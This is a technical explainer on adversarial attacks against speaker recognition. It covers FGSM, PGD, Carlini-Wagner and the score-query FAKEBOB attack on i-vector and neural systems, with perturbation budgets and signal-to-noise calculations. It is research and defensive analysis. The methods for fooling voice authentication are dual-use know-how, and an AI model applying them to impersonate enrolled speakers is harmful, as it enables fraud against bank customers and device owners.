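# Adversarial attacks on speaker recognition through the raw waveform: perturbation budgets, signal-to-noise ratio and audibility

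## What does it mean to attack a speaker recognition system through its waveform?

Speaker recognition is the automatic identification of a person from a recording of their voice. Banks use it to authenticate customers over the phone, smart speakers use it to tell their owner from other people, and forensic examiners use it to compare recordings. An adversarial attack on such a system adds a small signal to a recording, computed to make the system give the wrong answer about who is talking while a human listener still hears the original speaker. Researchers first demonstrated attacks of this kind on image classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful attack on speaker recognition to 2018.

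### Speech as numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The resulting sequence of amplitude samples is the waveform. A sampling rate can represent frequencies only up to half its value, according to *Waveform*, a chapter of Aalto University's online speech processing textbook. Most of the energy in speech lies below 8,000 Hz, so 16,000 samples a second are enough for most purposes. At that rate, three seconds of speech contain 48,000 numbers.

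A sound file typically stores each sample as a signed 16-bit integer, which can take 65,536 values. Software usually divides each integer by 32,768, which puts the samples between -1 and 1 and makes the smallest step about 0.00003. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) follows this convention in its FAKEBOB attack, which rescales the recording to between -1 and 1, adds the perturbation, keeps every sum inside that range and converts the result back into a valid audio file. If the file holds 16-bit integers, rounding during this conversion erases any change smaller than half a step.

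Engineers compare signal levels in decibels, a logarithmic scale for ratios. A signal's power is its mean squared amplitude, and its RMS level is the square root of its power. A power ratio R is 10 log₁₀ R decibels, and an amplitude ratio r is 20 log₁₀ r decibels. The two formulas give the same result for the same pair of signals because power grows with the square of amplitude, and 10 log₁₀ r² equals 20 log₁₀ r. Multiplying the amplitude by ten multiplies the power by a hundred, which is an increase of 20 dB by either formula. Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB. According to Aalto University's *Signal energy*, the decibel scale is also closer than raw energy values to how humans perceive acoustic energy.

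The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an attacked recording is the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation, expressed in decibels. At 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation but only about 32 times its RMS level. Chen and colleagues report an average SNR of 31.5 dB for one set of attacks and describe this as a perturbation of less than 0.071%. That percentage is a ratio of powers, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of RMS levels. Measured by RMS level, the same perturbation is about 2.7% of the speech.

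### From an utterance to a decision

Speaker recognition systems perform one of three tasks. In closed-set identification, the system compares a recording with a group of enrolled speakers and names the one with the highest score, even if the person talking is not enrolled. Open-set identification adds a threshold, and the system rejects the recording as a stranger's if the highest score falls below it. In verification, the system accepts a claim to be a particular enrolled speaker if the score reaches a threshold. An attacker therefore only has to change the ranking in closed-set identification and only has to reach the threshold in verification. To pass as a chosen speaker in open-set identification, the attacker has to do both, which is why Chen and colleagues treat it as the hardest of the three tasks.

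Suppose a caller claims to be an enrolled customer and speaks for three seconds. The front end, the first stage of the system, cuts the 48,000 samples into short overlapping frames. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses 25-millisecond frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, so three seconds give about 300 frames. For each frame, the front end computes the energy in a set of frequency bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones (the mel scale, modelled on hearing). The logarithms of these energies form a log-Mel spectrogram. Another transform turns each frame into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Li and colleagues keep 24 per frame, which reduces the 48,000 samples to roughly 7,000 numbers, and they discard the frames that contain no speech.

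The next stage condenses these frames into a speaker embedding, a single vector of fixed length however long the caller spoke. In an x-vector system, a neural network processes each frame together with its neighbours, a pooling layer takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole utterance, and further layers produce the vector. The older i-vector method uses a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of the speech of many people, instead of a neural network. It measures how the utterance deviates from this model and compresses the deviation, to 400 numbers in Li and colleagues' system.

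The system compares the caller's embedding with the embedding of the recordings the customer supplied at enrolment. The score may be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Li and colleagues instead use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which gives the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the likelihood of the two embeddings if one person produced both divided by their likelihood if two people did. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches the threshold.

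Nearly all of this is smooth arithmetic, so someone who knows the parameters can calculate how the score would change if any one of the 48,000 samples changed slightly. Most of the attacks use this calculation.

### Two senses of "raw waveform"

The phrase "operating on raw waveforms" can describe the recognition model or the attack, and papers use it for both.

Some models take the samples directly and have no fixed front end. *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) introduced SincNet, which reads the waveform in chunks of 200 milliseconds. Its first layer is a bank of 80 band-pass filters, each 251 samples long, and standard network layers follow. SincNet learns only the lower and upper cutoff frequencies of each filter, 160 numbers in all, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer of that size would learn every filter value, about 20,000 numbers.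 After training, the filters concentrated on the region of vocal pitch and on two higher bands, around 500 Hz and from 900 to 1,400 Hz, where the first and second resonances of many vowels lie.

Ravanelli and Bengio compared closed-set identification errors across front ends, on two collections of read speech:

| Input to the network | TIMIT, 462 speakers | LibriSpeech, 2,484 speakers |
|---|---|---|
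| MFCCs | 0.99% | 2.02% |
| Mel filter-bank energies | 0.86% | 1.55% |
| Samples, ordinary first layer | 1.65% | 1.00% |
| Samples, SincNet | 0.85% | 0.96% |

On the smaller collection, SincNet only matched the filter-bank features, so learning from samples did not help everywhere. These error rates are still low for a network that receives no hand-made features.

In the other sense, the attacker perturbs the samples, and the model may compute any features from them. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) attacks a convolutional network with a log-Mel front end. The front end has no trainable parameters, but it is differentiable. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the loss to each sample is its sensitivity to each feature times that feature's sensitivity to the sample, summed over all the features. The attacker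 can therefore carry the gradient back through the spectrogram to obtain a perturbation of the samples, just as with SincNet. Unlike SincNet, however, a log-Mel spectrogram discards the signal's phase and merges neighbouring frequencies, so any part of a perturbation that changes only the discarded information has no effect on the model's output.

Both designs are in current use. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), whose literature search runs to March 2026, describes a progression from Gaussian mixture models and i-vectors to deep embedding networks such as ECAPA-TDNN. ECAPA-TDNN is a descendant of the x-vector network and normally takes mel-based features as input. The newest systems the survey describes join a pre-trained audio encoder that reads samples directly, such as WavLM, to a large language model, which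 is asked in words about the speaker's identity. These systems at first performed much worse than ECAPA-TDNN, but after further training they match or beat the established models in some tests on short utterances. Much of the early attack literature concerns i-vectors, x-vectors and small convolutional networks, and its figures may not apply to the newer families.

### What the attacker knows and wants

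An adversarial example is a recording that a person takes for ordinary speech but the model gets wrong. Lan and colleagues define it by three conditions: the recording is the sum x + δ of genuine speech x and a perturbation δ, the model's output for it differs from the true label, and the size of δ stays below a bound.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which few real attackers have. Jati and colleagues choose this setting anyway because it does not rely on any part of the model staying secret. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but papers differ on what such an attacker can still see. Chen and colleagues allow access to the decision and every enrolled speaker's score, and estimate the gradient by submitting 50 noisy copies of the recording at each step. Kamel and colleagues would call that grey-box, and reserve "black-box"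 for an attacker who sees only acceptance or rejection. An attacker without scores can instead craft the perturbation on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. These attacks differ greatly in difficulty, so a black-box success rate means little unless we know what the system returned to the attacker.

An attack is targeted if it must make the system output one chosen speaker, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction does not apply to verification, where there is only one enrolled speaker to imitate. An attack can also make a verification system reject the enrolled speaker, but Li and colleagues give this little weight because random noise can do the same.

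Accuracy, the share of recordings whose speaker the system identifies correctly, suits untargeted attacks on identification. However, it also counts mistakes the system makes without any attack. Jati and colleagues' model was right on 94% of clean recordings, so the other 6% were already errors. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial recordings that achieve the attacker's aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system names the speaker the attacker chose, which is a much stricter test than naming any wrong speaker when the system distinguishes hundreds of them.

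Verification has two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor recordings that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is their value when they are equal, and it lets researchers compare systems without first agreeing on a threshold. It needs careful interpretation when a system is under attack. Li and colleagues raise impostor scores and lower genuine ones, which increases one system's equal error rate from 7.20% to 97.64%. Random guessing would give 50%, and at 97.64% the system ranks almost every impostor above the genuine speaker. But a deployed system has a fixed threshold, and an intruder cares about the false acceptance rate at that threshold.

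### The first attacks altered features

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, added their perturbation directly to the network's inputs, the Mel spectrum or the MFCCs, after the front end had computed them from the waveform. On YOHO, a speech corpus for verification research, false acceptance rose from 1.46% to 69.76% for the Mel-spectrum model and from 4.88% to 94.63% for the MFCC model. A year later, Li and colleagues attacked i-vector systems the same way and raised false acceptance from 7.20% to 96.87%.

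An altered table of features may not correspond to any sound. Kreuk and colleagues used overlapping 64-millisecond frames starting every 4 milliseconds, so each sample belongs to 16 frames, and a change that suits one frame may conflict with the changes needed in the others. The features also lack phase, which anyone rebuilding a waveform has to estimate or borrow. Turning the altered features into audio and running it through the front end produces somewhat different features, which may no longer fool the model.

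Both groups rebuilt audio for some tests, and the effects there were weaker. Kreuk and colleagues reconstructed waveforms from examples made on the Mel-spectrum model and gave them to the MFCC model. Its accuracy fell from 81% on reconstructed clean speech to 62.25%, a loss of about 19 points. The direct attack on the Mel-spectrum model had lowered accuracy by 48 points. Li and colleagues combined altered power spectra with the phase of the original recording and tested the resulting audio on an i-vector system that used MFCCs. At a perturbation limit of 1, the limit used in their listening test, the system's equal error rate rose only from 7.20% to 13.82%. It reached 50% at a limit of 5, which they did not include in the listening test.

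These experiments changed the target model and converted the features to audio at the same time, so we can't tell which change weakened the attack. Neither paper measures how much of the white-box success remains after features are converted to audio and back. Chen and colleagues and Jati and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the perturbation directly to the waveform samples, so the result is already a recording.

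Attacking the waveform also changes what the limit on the perturbation means. A fixed-size step in a log power spectrum multiplies the power by a fixed factor, so it changes the waveform a lot where the speech is loud and hardly at all where it is faint. A limit on the samples allows the same change in a shouted vowel as in the silence after it.

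## How does an infinity-norm budget limit a perturbation?

The budget is a single number, ε, and the attacker may not move any sample by more than that. The infinity norm of a perturbation δ is its largest absolute value,

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|),

and the constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If ε is 0.002 and a speech sample is 0.3, the attacked sample must lie between 0.298 and 0.302. The attacker may change as many samples as they like, and a large change at one sample does not reduce the allowance at the next.

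The main alternative to the infinity norm is the l2 norm, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ², which limits the perturbation's total energy. In a three-second recording of 48,000 samples, changing every sample by 0.002 gives an l2 norm of about 0.44. An attacker limited only by that l2 norm could leave 99% of the recording alone and change each sample in a 30-millisecond stretch by 0.02, ten times as much, or put the entire perturbation into one loud click. An infinity-norm bound of 0.002 rules out both. Unlike a fixed l2 bound, however, it permits twice as much total energy in a recording that is twice as long.

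Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than this at every pixel. In their best-known demonstration, ε was the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This justification does not apply to the budgets in audio papers. An ε of 0.002 is about 66 times the smallest step of a 16-bit recording, so the file preserves the perturbation, and limited precision is no reason for a model's output to stay the same.

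### The same budget on different scales

Multiplying ε by 32,768 converts it from the scale of -1 to 1 into 16-bit steps. Its level in decibels relative to full scale, the largest amplitude the format can hold, is 20 log₁₀ ε. The table converts some of the values that Jati and colleagues tested (0.0005 to 0.005) and that Chen and colleagues tested for FAKEBOB (0.001 to 0.05).

| ε, samples from -1 to 1 | 16-bit steps | Relative to full scale | Same budget, samples from 0 to 1 |
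|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | -66 dB | 0.00025 |
| 0.001 | 33 | -60 dB | 0.0005 |
| 0.002 | 66 | -54 dB | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 164 | -46 dB | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 328 | -40 dB | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 1,638 | -26 dB | 0.025 |

The limit that ε sets depends on the amplitude scale of the samples. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a speech-to-text system and kept the samples as 16-bit integers, with a maximum of 32,768. On their scale, the budget of 0.002 would be about 66. With a budget of 0.002 on 16-bit integers, rounding would erase any change. A budget of 66 on samples between -1 and 1 would allow any waveform.

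One of Jati and colleagues' formulas gives the attacked signal a range of 0 to 1. If that were correct, their ε of 0.002 would be 0.004 on the scale from -1 to 1, or 131 steps. The range was probably carried over from the image version of the attack, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. FAKEBOB explicitly uses -1 to 1, and at the same ε, on recordings from the same corpus, its perturbations are about as strong relative to the speech as those of Jati and colleagues, which suggests that they used the same scale.

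Some papers give the limit relative to the speech instead. Carlini and Wagner subtract the peak level of the recording from the peak level of the perturbation, both in decibels. If the speech peaks at 0.5, an ε of 0.002 is -48 dB by this measure, but if it peaks at 0.1, the same ε is -34 dB. Their attacks averaged -31 dB. This measure compares peak levels, whereas an SNR compares average powers, so -31 dB here does not mean an SNR of 31 dB.

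### One step: the fast gradient sign method

White-box attacks start from the model's loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the model confidently names the true speaker y and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss has one entry per sample, gᵢ, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that sample rises. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. Under an infinity-norm budget, the attacker can maximise each term separately, by setting δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to -ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

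x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

To make the model name a chosen speaker, the attacker calculates the loss for that speaker and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM uses the whole budget at nearly every sample because its rule ignores the size of gᵢ. Changing one sample by less than ε would increase the loss by less, and the attacker could not use the remainder at another sample. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial images, points out that ε is both the limit and the amount of the change. A sample stays unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero, which could happen in a pause if the front end discards silent frames. But *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline whose front end normalises the features by their mean and variance before it removes the silent frames.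 Samples in a pause can therefore still slightly affect the result, in which case FGSM changes them by the full ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have a large effect. If the model has n weights of average size m, the FGSM perturbation moves its output by εmn. Random noise of the same amplitude mostly cancels out. With 48,000 weights of equal size, noise that is +ε or -ε at random typically moves the output by about √48,000 × εm, which is 219 times less than the FGSM perturbation does. Speaker models are not linear, and they average over frames, so each sample has less influence in a longer recording, and the attacker does not automatically get a larger effect. The attacker still has an advantage over random noise because they choose every sign to push the loss the same way.

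The upper half of the table shows FGSM on four invented samples with ε = 0.002, and the lower half shows two steps of an iterative attack from the same starting point.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.3000 | -0.1200 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.8 | -0.05 | 0.3 | -0.002 |
| FGSM perturbation | +0.0020 | -0.0020 | +0.0020 | -0.0020 |
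| Speech after FGSM | 0.3020 | -0.1220 | 0.0120 | -0.0020 |
| Iterative attack, perturbation after step 1 | +0.0015 | -0.0015 | +0.0015 | -0.0015 |
| Gradient at the new point | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | -0.004 |
| After step 2, before clipping | +0.0030 | 0.0000 | +0.0030 | -0.0030 |
| After step 2, clipped to ε | +0.0020 | 0.0000 | +0.0020 | -0.0020 |

Sample 4 is silent and its gradient is 400 times smaller than that of sample 1, but FGSM changes both by the same amount. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an l2-bounded variant of FGSM, which divides the gradient by its l2 norm, so each sample changes in proportion to its gradient. With the same total energy as the FGSM step, this variant would change the four samples by about 0.0037, -0.0002, 0.0014 and -0.00001. The first change exceeds the infinity-norm budget, and the last would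 round to zero at 16 bits.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original recording, and relies on it over the whole distance ε. For a linear model that gives the best possible perturbation within the budget. The loss of a neural network curves, so the gradient may change direction before the step ends. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and calculates the gradient again after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, calls this projected gradient descent (PGD) and writes each step as

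xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(gₖ) )

where α is the step size, gₖ is the gradient at xₖ, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an infinity-norm budget, the projection is simple clipping. Any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε away, and the other samples stay where they are. An l2 projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation by one common factor.

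The lower half of the table uses a step size of 0.0015. In the second step, samples 1, 3 and 4 exceed the budget, and clipping returns them to 0.002. Sample 2's gradient has changed sign, so the second step cancels the first and the sample returns to its original value. This cannot happen with FGSM, which takes only one step.

Jati and colleagues use a step size of ε/5, or 0.0004, and take 100 steps. A sample that starts with no perturbation then needs at least five steps in the same direction to reach the limit. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues say helps it find a better solution. PGD is still a standard way to test image classifiers. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that reliably estimating a model's robustness may require thousands of steps.

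### The smallest sufficient change

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner reversed this in an earlier paper on images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive as long as the attack fails and drops to zero or below once it succeeds. The constant c sets how much success counts against size. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the input almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the perturbation comes out bigger than necessary. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They therefore search for the smallest c that works for each input.

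The usual choice of f for a targeted attack, as *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives it, is

f(x′) = max( R(x′) - Zₜ(x′), -κ )

where Zₜ is the model's score for the target t and R is the highest score of any other class. Suppose the target speaker has a score of 4 and the strongest rival has 7, so f is 3. If the confidence margin κ is 0, f stops falling once the two scores are equal. If κ is 5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5. Beyond that point, only the first term of the objective matters, and further optimisation makes the perturbation smaller. A larger κ therefore gives a more secure misclassification in exchange for a larger perturbation.

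Like ε, κ depends on the scale used. Jati and colleagues apply the formula to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and try margins from 0 to 0.1. Chen, Zhao and colleagues use margins from 0 to 50, which only make sense for scores that aren't limited to that range. Jati and colleagues also use different notation, with δ for the margin and η for the perturbation.

The altered samples must also stay within the range the format allows. For pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, so the pixel stays in range whatever value w takes. Samples between -1 and 1 can be written as tanh(w) for the same reason.

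Minimising the infinity norm directly is difficult because it depends only on the largest sample. Reducing that sample makes another the largest, so the process tends to oscillate rather than converge. In their speech-to-text attack, Carlini and Wagner avoid this by minimising the squared l2 norm under a cap on the peak amplitude. When they find a perturbation that works, they lower the cap and repeat until they find no further solution.

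### An attacker who sees only scores

FAKEBOB replaces the gradient in these methods with an estimate from m = 50 noisy copies of the current recording. The noise in copy j is σuⱼ, where uⱼ is Gaussian and σ = 0.001. Chen and colleagues compute a loss f from the scores of each copy and take

ĝ = (1 / mσ) · Σ f(x + σuⱼ) uⱼ

as the gradient. The noise comes in mirrored pairs, u and -u. If the loss is higher for one member of a pair than for the other, the estimate tilts towards the noise that raised it, and the attack then moves in the opposite direction. The rest is the same as in PGD: a step of fixed size along the sign of the estimate, then clipping to ε. The noisy copies themselves may exceed ε. With σ = 0.001, about 5% of their samples differ from the current recording by more than 0.002. This does not matter, because they are only queries and the attacker never uses them as the final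 recording.

The estimate is crude because fifty copies give only 25 independent directions, while a three-second recording has 48,000 dimensions. If the gradient is spread evenly over the samples, a rough calculation suggests that each estimate gets only about 51% of the signs right. FAKEBOB still moves every sample by a full step each time, so much of the change in each step does nothing useful. The attack therefore needs many steps for the small surplus of correct signs to add up.

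The loss is Carlini and Wagner's with one addition for systems that can reject a speaker. In verification, it is

f(x) = max( θ - S(x), -κ )

where S(x) is the score and θ the acceptance threshold. For open-set identification, the higher of θ and the best rival's score takes the place of θ. For example, one of their i-vector systems had a threshold of 1.45. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the target's score reaches 1.45 and leads the others, and with κ = 0.5 it continues to 1.95. The attacker does not know θ, so Chen and colleagues first estimate it from the system's responses. For this system they obtained 1.47.

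### How much of the budget each attack uses

Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran these attacks on an i-vector system with ten enrolled speakers and an ε of 0.002, and reported each attack's average SNR. Every attack used the same recordings, so the differences in SNR show how strong each perturbation was relative to FGSM's, whose RMS level is close to ε.

| Attack | RMS level of the perturbation, FGSM = 100% |
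|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 61% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 73% |
| FAKEBOB | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner l2, κ = 0 | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner l2, κ = 20 | 21% |
| Carlini-Wagner l2, κ = 50 | 80% |

PGD stays below 100% because of samples like sample 2 in the example, whose gradient changes sign from step to step. The perturbation hardly grows after 20 steps. This fits Jati and colleagues' suggestion that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to reach the edge of the allowed set, although they were writing about a different model, which they had trained to resist attack.

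FAKEBOB uses as much of the budget as PGD, even though it stops as soon as the system gives the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues say they designed it to reduce the loss quickly, not to keep the perturbation small. An attack that barely succeeds can therefore still change almost every sample by close to the limit.

The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 needs only 6% because its objective penalises any change that does not help the attack. It has no fixed ε, and its perturbation grows with κ until, at κ = 50, it is stronger than PGD's. Perturbation size also varies between versions of the attack. Jati and colleagues use an infinity-norm version that searches for the minimum perturbation, and its perturbations are about 30 dB weaker than those of FGSM and PGD, or roughly 3% of their RMS level. The infinity-norm version from Chen, Zhao and colleagues takes only the loss function from Carlini and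 Wagner and optimises it with PGD. After 100 steps it reaches 72%, almost the same as ordinary PGD.

Rounding samples to save them as a file can also remove very small perturbations. Chen, Zhao and colleagues store each attacked recording as 16-bit integers before they test it, and 6% of ε is still about four integer steps. The l2 perturbation of Jati and colleagues is about 45 dB below their FGSM perturbation, so its RMS level is roughly a third of one step. Rounding would erase most of it, so the attack's success on unrounded samples may not carry over to an ordinary sound file.

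### What the bound leaves out

Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure perfectly captures human perception of images, and they declined to say which was best. For sound, the infinity norm fails to capture some specific aspects of perception.

An infinity-norm budget does not depend on frequency. Adding 0.002 to every sample produces a constant offset, which nobody can hear. Adding a 3,000 Hz tone with a peak of 0.002 uses the same budget, and human hearing is very sensitive at that frequency. The bound treats the two as equal because it applies to each sample separately, while frequency depends on how successive samples relate to each other.

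An infinity-norm budget also sets the same limit however loud the speech is at a given moment. A change of 0.002 is less than 1% of a sample at 0.3, in the middle of a vowel, but half of a sample at 0.004, in a faint consonant. In a pause where the background noise is around 0.0005, the perturbation can be four times as large as the noise, and listeners are most likely to notice it in pauses. Measuring the perturbation against the peak of the speech, as Carlini and Wagner do for audio, adjusts for the overall level of a recording but not for its quiet moments.

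The bound also rules out some changes that no one would hear. Turning the volume down by 1% changes a sample of 0.3 by 0.003, which exceeds a budget of 0.002. Delaying a 200 Hz tone with a peak of 0.3 by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, changes individual samples by up to 0.024, more than ten times the budget.

The budget stays the same when the volume of the original recording changes. If one recording has half the amplitude of another, an ε of 0.002 allows a perturbation that is twice as strong, relative to the speech, in the quieter recording.

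## What signal-to-noise ratio does a given budget produce?

A budget sets the lowest SNR that an attack on a given recording can have. In terms of RMS levels, the SNR is

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (RMS level of the speech / RMS level of the perturbation)

Under a budget of ε, no sample of the perturbation has a square larger than ε². The mean square can't be larger than ε² either, so the RMS level is at most ε. It follows that

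SNR ≥ 20 log₁₀ (RMS level of the speech / ε)

An attack reaches this minimum SNR only if it changes every sample by exactly ε. There is no corresponding maximum, because the attacker can use as little of the budget as they like. Halving ε raises the minimum by 6 dB, and dividing ε by ten raises it by 20 dB. The formula also gives the largest ε that guarantees a chosen SNR. For an SNR of at least 40 dB, ε can be at most a hundredth of the speech's RMS level.

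The table gives the minimum signal-to-noise ratio for speech with an RMS level of 0.065 (24 dB below full scale), a plausible level for the audiobook recordings that several of these papers use.

| ε | Lowest possible SNR | Perturbation at that SNR, as a share of the speech's RMS level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 42.3 dB | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 36.3 dB | 1.5% |
| 0.002 | 30.2 dB | 3.1% |
| 0.0035 | 25.4 dB | 5.4% |
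| 0.005 | 22.3 dB | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 dB | 15% |
| 0.05 | 2.3 dB | 77% |

For a given recording and budget ε, the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest when every sample of the perturbation is at -ε or ε, which gives an RMS level of ε. The ratio rises above this floor when samples fall between those limits. A sine wave that peaks at ε has an RMS level of ε/√2, which puts the ratio 3 dB above the floor. Random noise spread evenly between -ε and ε has an RMS level of ε/√3, which puts it 4.8 dB above. An attack with an RMS level of ε/10 puts it 20 dB above.

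### Attacks that fill the budget

Jati and colleagues measured the SNR of four attacks on one speaker identification model. They used 100 hours of clean speech from 251 speakers in LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading audiobooks. They trained the model on 90% of each speaker's recordings and attacked it on the other 10%. The model has a log-Mel front end followed by eight stacks of convolutional layers. It has 219,000 trainable parameters, about a twentieth as many as the x-vector-style network they trained for comparison. The attacks were untargeted, and each SNR is a mean over all the attacked test recordings.

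At an ε of 0.002, FGSM and PGD both gave an SNR of about 30 dB, which is why Jati and colleagues chose that budget for their main experiments. The table gives 30.2 dB, but this agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the speech level of 0.065 is an assumption, and some level would fit any single result. Comparing two budgets is a better test because the speech level cancels out of the difference in SNR. For FGSM on VoxCeleb, a corpus of celebrity interviews taken from YouTube, the published SNRs are 41.40 dB at an ε of 0.001 and 27.44 dB at 0.005. The difference is 13.96 dB, and the formula predicts 13.98 dB.

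The formula also works for very large budgets. Jati and colleagues raised ε to 0.2 for one randomly chosen recording, and the SNR of FGSM and PGD fell below -10 dB. At that budget, the lowest possible SNR for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.065 is -9.8 dB, so this recording was probably slightly quieter.

If FGSM changes every sample by the full budget, its SNR should not depend on the model under attack. In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition*, Yao, Luo and Zhang (2023) attacked four speaker verification networks using the same VoxCeleb recordings. FGSM's average SNR was 30.11 dB on three networks and 30.12 dB on the fourth, even though it fooled some far more often than others.

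In the measurements of Jati and colleagues, PGD's SNR was close to FGSM's because they used 100 steps of ε/5. If the direction of every step were random, the perturbation at a given sample would be about equally likely to be at any of the eleven positions from -ε to ε after 100 steps. Its RMS level would be 63% of ε, which puts the SNR only 4 dB above the floor. When the gradient mostly keeps its sign, the perturbation spends more time at the limit and the SNR is closer to the floor. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured 73% of the budget for 100 steps, which puts the SNR 2.7 dB above the floor.

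### Attacks that leave much of the budget unused

An iterative attack that takes fewer and smaller steps can produce a signal-to-noise ratio well above the minimum for its budget. Yao and colleagues also tested I-FGSM, a version of PGD that starts from the original recording. They used ten steps of ε/10, so a sample changes by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction. I-FGSM gave between 36.3 and 40.0 dB, depending on the network, compared with 30.1 dB for FGSM at the same ε.

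The 40.0 dB came from RawNet3, the only one of the four networks that reads the waveform directly. Ten steps in random directions would give an RMS level of √10 × ε/10, or about 0.32ε, which puts the SNR 10 dB above the floor. On RawNet3, the SNR for I-FGSM was 9.9 dB higher than for FGSM, so the gradient at a typical sample seems to have changed sign almost at random between steps. Yao and colleagues also added momentum to the attack, so that each step follows a running sum of the gradients so far. This keeps samples moving in the same direction, and it lowered the SNR to between 32.5 and 33.0 dB.

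When a table lists these attacks at the same ε, their perturbations therefore differ in strength by up to 10 dB. Yao and colleagues instead matched the attacks by SNR in their speaker identification experiments, at an average of 33.5 dB.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks minimise the perturbation, so their SNR is much further above the floor. In the experiments of Jati and colleagues, the infinity-norm version had an SNR of roughly 60 dB at an ε of 0.002, and its SNR fell more slowly than that of FGSM and PGD as ε increased. At an ε of 0.2, its SNR was still 10 dB, while FGSM and PGD were below -10 dB. For this attack, ε limits the size of the perturbation but is a poor guide to its actual size.

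The l2 version had an SNR of about 75 dB, which hardly changed when Jati and colleagues raised the confidence margin from 0 to 0.1. This may be because the margin applies to probabilities. If two speakers share nearly all the probability, a lead of 0.1 means 0.55 against 0.45, a difference of only 0.2 in the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

### What early stopping does to the SNR

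FAKEBOB stops as soon as it succeeds, but at an ε of 0.002 stopping early makes almost no difference to the SNR. A step can be as large as 0.001, so two steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit. Chen and colleagues attacked an i-vector system for open-set identification and grouped the attacks by the target speaker's score for the original recording. Recordings that scored close to the threshold needed 4 steps on average and ended at 31.8 dB, while those with the lowest scores needed 187 and ended at 31.4 dB.

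A larger budget moves the limit further away but doesn't change the maximum step. Chen and colleagues varied ε in closed-set identification on the i-vector system and an older type that scores speech directly with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). The table compares their results with the floor for speech at 0.065.

| ε | Floor | SNR, i-vector | Steps, i-vector | SNR, GMM | Steps, GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
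| 0.001 | 36.3 dB | 36.4 dB | 276 | 35.7 dB | 106 |
| 0.002 | 30.2 dB | 30.2 dB | 124 | 29.3 dB | 40 |
| 0.003 | 26.7 dB | 26.3 dB | 76 | 26.1 dB | 27 |
| 0.004 | 24.2 dB | 23.8 dB | 56 | 24.0 dB | 21 |
| 0.005 | 22.3 dB | 21.8 dB | 44 | 22.3 dB | 19 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 dB | 16.2 dB | 23 | 19.1 dB | 16 |
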